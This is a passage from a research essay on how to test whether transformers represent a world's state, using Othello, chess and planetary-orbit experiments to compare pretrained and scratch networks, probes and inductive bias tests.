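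The theory of in-context learning is still unsettled, even for the kinds of function that transformers do learn in context, according to *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026). *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the standard way to study the question is still to train small transformers from scratch. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) instead examines models trained on web corpora, and finds that they combine general pattern matching with reliance on the statistics of particular patterns.

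The objection about training applies less to Othello-GPT, because it learned by ordinary next-token prediction. But as with the regression networks, researchers trained it only on the task they later tested.

### Pretrained, then fine-tuned

If a fine-tuned model encodes the board, then web-trained weights and this amount of game data are together enough to produce a board representation. Claiming that the model already had most of the representation before fine-tuning also requires assuming that fine-tuning exposed it instead of building it. That assumption is risky, and a probe score from the fine-tuned model alone does not support it.

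Supporting this claim requires running the same probe on the model before fine-tuning and on a network with random weights. The experiments with BART and T5 included both comparisons but mostly tested easy cases.

If Othello moves are encoded as 60 new tokens, testing the model before fine-tuning does not give a meaningful baseline, because the tokens' embeddings are still random. To get one, researchers would need to write the moves in a notation the model already knows, which brings back the confounds of tokenization and prior exposure.

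### Pretrained and only probed

This design examines a web-trained model as it is. To conclude that the model keeps track of a world, researchers need to show that the world's state can be read from the activations, that the model computed it, and that the model uses it. Activations also carry information about the input, so a powerful probe with enough labelled examples can learn the rules and compute the state from the moves, even if the model did not. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell raises this concern about the first probes of Othello-GPT, which were nonlinear.

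Linear probes and interventions later answered much of the objection for Othello-GPT. Web-trained models need the same tests, including the same probes on a network of the same size with random weights. Vafa, Chang and colleagues point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations. A probe can't show which of them the model uses, so interventions are particularly important.

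Even a model that passes all these tests may, as with chess, have learned the game from game records and not from ordinary language.

### Synthetic data in the corpus, and domains taken out

Mixing synthetic data into pretraining is the design closest to practice, since companies such as OpenAI have included chess games in their corpora. Suppose a model trained on web text and chess games encodes the board, and a control trained on the same web text plus an equal amount of other text does not. Then the difference comes from the games and not from the extra training tokens. It is harder to tell whether the games taught the model the rules or helped it use discussions of chess elsewhere in the corpus.

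When the synthetic data comes before the web text, the comparison can show that early training changes what the network learns later, but not that a representation of the synthetic world survives the web training.

Pretraining the same model with and without a domain's text would show whether an ability depends on that text. The chess experiments lack this control. For chess, the filter could fail, because it has to catch game records, position strings, books and forum threads in many languages without removing unrelated text that looks similar.

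Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so at 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 4,900 times as much compute as one with a billion. The smaller pair needs far less compute, but games are such a small share of web text that neither small model may learn the board, which would make the comparison uninformative.

Researchers could also keep the game records but shuffle the moves within each one, much as Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in web text. The notation and the frequency of each move would stay the same, but the moves would no longer describe a real game. This would test whether the model learned to track the board from the order of the moves, although discussions of chess would remain in the corpus.

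| Design | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support | Control needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | This architecture and objective can produce a world representation | Web training produces one | The same tests on a web-trained model and on random weights |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Web-trained weights can reach the representation with this data | The model had it before fine-tuning | The same probe before fine-tuning, and a scratch network with the same data |
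| Pretrained and only probed | The model's activations contain the state | The model uses it, or learned it from ordinary language | Random weights, simple probes, interventions |
| Mixed into pretraining | Adding the data changes what the model encodes | The synthetic data did this without help from related web text | The same corpus with other text in place of the data |
| Before pretraining | Early synthetic data changes later learning | The model still represents the synthetic world | An equal amount of ordinary text first |
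| Domain removed | The ability depends on text from that domain | Larger models depend on it too | Removal of an equal amount of unrelated text |

Every row also needs several seeds, since runs that differ only in the order of their data can learn different algorithms.

### When a network fails

Suppose a pretrained model learns to track a world from 3,000 examples and a network trained from scratch on the same examples fails. We can conclude from this that the representation depends on web text only if more data or better tuning would not have helped the scratch network. In Othello, more data brought every scratch network close to making only legal moves.

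A network that starts from random weights has to learn its symbols as well as the rules. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, measured how much data the symbols alone can take. They trained small transformers to continue waves whose heights they had rounded to one of V values, with a separate token for each value. They then tested how well a straight line through the embeddings recovered the true heights, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The shortfall followed

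1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens. With 1,024 values, the shortfall is about 0.13 after 10,000 tokens and 0.009 after 100,000. Going from 64 values to 1,024 takes about 25 times as much data for the same accuracy. A scratch network with a large vocabulary and a few thousand examples may therefore fail before the rules of the world become the main difficulty. With very little data, the fit also improved at first and then got worse as the network overfitted, so a probe applied only at the end of training could miss what the network had encoded earlier.

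Conversely, a pretrained model that learns a game more slowly than a scratch model may still be reusing some of its pretraining. Suppose a scratch network takes 4,000 steps to learn the tokens and 6,000 to learn the rules. A pretrained network might take 9,000 steps to connect the new tokens to its existing layers, then only 2,000 to learn the rules because it reuses attention heads that already track changes. It would finish 1,000 steps later despite the reuse. Because learning speed combines both stages, researchers need to test for reuse directly by transferring or resetting particular parts of the network, as the embedding transplant did for addition.

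Negative results from probes and from training on mixtures need similar caution. A probe may fail because its labels are wrong, or because it tests for a complete inventory of facts in a model that gathers them only when a prompt requires it. A model trained on a mixture may fail to encode the board because the mixture had too few games to make that encoding a good use of the model's capacity.

### Testing what a network learns next

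Vafa and colleagues test for a world model by how a network generalizes from a small new task. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although it does not read activations. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when its examples are consistent with many. For Othello, the test works as follows:

1. Assign every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 move sequences, each labelled according to the board it leads to.
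3. Record the labels that the network predicts for other sequences.
4. Return to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

A board that did not appear in the examples has no correct label, so the test does not measure accuracy. Instead it compares the predictions for pairs of sequences. If two sequences lead to the same board, a network that relies on the board should give them the same label every time. If they lead to different boards, the labels should match only by chance. Let mₖ(x) be the label predicted for sequence x in round k, and φ(x) the board that x leads to. The two measures are

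R = P(mₖ(x) = mₖ(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D = 1 − P(mₖ(x) = mₖ(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Vafa and colleagues rescale R and D so that 1 is perfect. Both scores are needed because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R but the worst possible D.

One study tested several architectures with and without earlier training on Othello games. It also fine-tuned each network on more natural questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

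| Network | Earlier training | R | D | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% |
| Transformer | Othello games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% |
| Mamba | None | 0.303 | 0.929 | 81.6% |
| Mamba | Othello games | 0.682 | 0.728 | 93.7% |
| RNN | None | 0.228 | 0.990 | 75.5% |
| RNN | Othello games | 0.632 | 0.797 | 79.2% |

Mamba and RNNs such as LSTMs read a sequence one token at a time. For the transformer, training on the games did not improve R and made D worse, but it raised accuracy on the disc question by 20 points. The transformer had therefore learned something useful about the board that these scores do not capture.

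*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* claims that networks with better scores also transfer better to new questions about the board. It supports this with correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 between R/(1 − D) and accuracy on three such questions, but omits their signs. All three are negative when recalculated from the published scores, so the networks with higher ratios transferred worse. The untrained RNN is an outlier, with a ratio of about 23 when no other network reaches 5, but the correlations are still negative, at about −0.6 to −0.7, among only the five networks trained on Othello games. The test therefore measures how a network extends arbitrary labels, and it is unclear whether this predicts how well the network will learn useful tasks.

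The trained networks' failures are more informative. The transformer's D was 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves and 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. It tended to treat boards as alike when they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense for a network trained to predict moves. This is consistent with the probes that recovered nearly every square from Othello-GPT, since a network can encode the whole board and still generalize by a coarser feature, such as which moves are legal. The test also covered only a small part of the game. All its sequences came from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network could not score well just by recognising which moves had occurred.

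### Orbits, and a dispute about the set-up

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 20 billion tokens of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search instead found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple model that was given the true masses and distances, so the search method does not explain the wrong laws.

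Liu and colleagues traced the failure partly to the tokens. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated random embedding for each bin. Even after training, the best linear fit between embeddings and coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, too poor to give accurate distances. They then trained new transformers on continuous coordinates with some noise added to the inputs. A network that saw the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), while one that saw only the last two encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

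The same architecture can therefore represent the same world in terms of ellipses or forces, depending on how much of the past it can use. The network with the longer context, which represented ellipses, also predicted orbits better, so accurate prediction is not evidence that a network represents forces. However, Liu and colleagues relied on ordinary linear probes and did not show that the two-position network would use forces when learning a new task.

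Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on web-trained models, using prompts instead of fine-tuning. They gave three models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing forces without explaining what the numbers measured. Across five solar systems, most results were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to the predictions was Newton's law. The models had certainly read about gravity, so knowing a law from text does not guarantee applying it to unlabelled data. But they also had to guess that the numbers were forces and write out hundreds of values, and either task could have caused the errors. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better.

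### Using the test on both starting points

The inductive bias probe suits a comparison between pretrained and scratch networks because it depends only on which sequences lead to the same state. It doesn't matter whether a network codes discs as black and white or as mine and yours, or at which layer. Researchers could train GPT-2 on Othello from both web-pretrained and random weights, with several seeds each, and then give every network the same 100 small tasks. Testing the pretrained and random networks before any Othello training would fill the other two cells of the two-by-two table, provided that the moves use tokens the web-trained model already knows.

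The settings would have to match closely. The Othello transformer's R was 0.862 and its D was 0.363 with 10 labelled examples per task instead of 100, and they were 0.578 and 0.853 with 500. A learning rate that suits only one starting point could also produce a gap that large.

Web-trained models also have general biases unrelated to Othello. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they tend to be biased toward rougher functions than the ones in its tests, and that further training can shift this bias. Researchers could separate such biases from a real reliance on the board by repeating the test with random labels that depend on something irrelevant, such as the square played on the third move. If the pretrained network groups sequences with the same third move more often than the scratch network does, a higher R for boards may reflect only a general tendency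 to group similar inputs.
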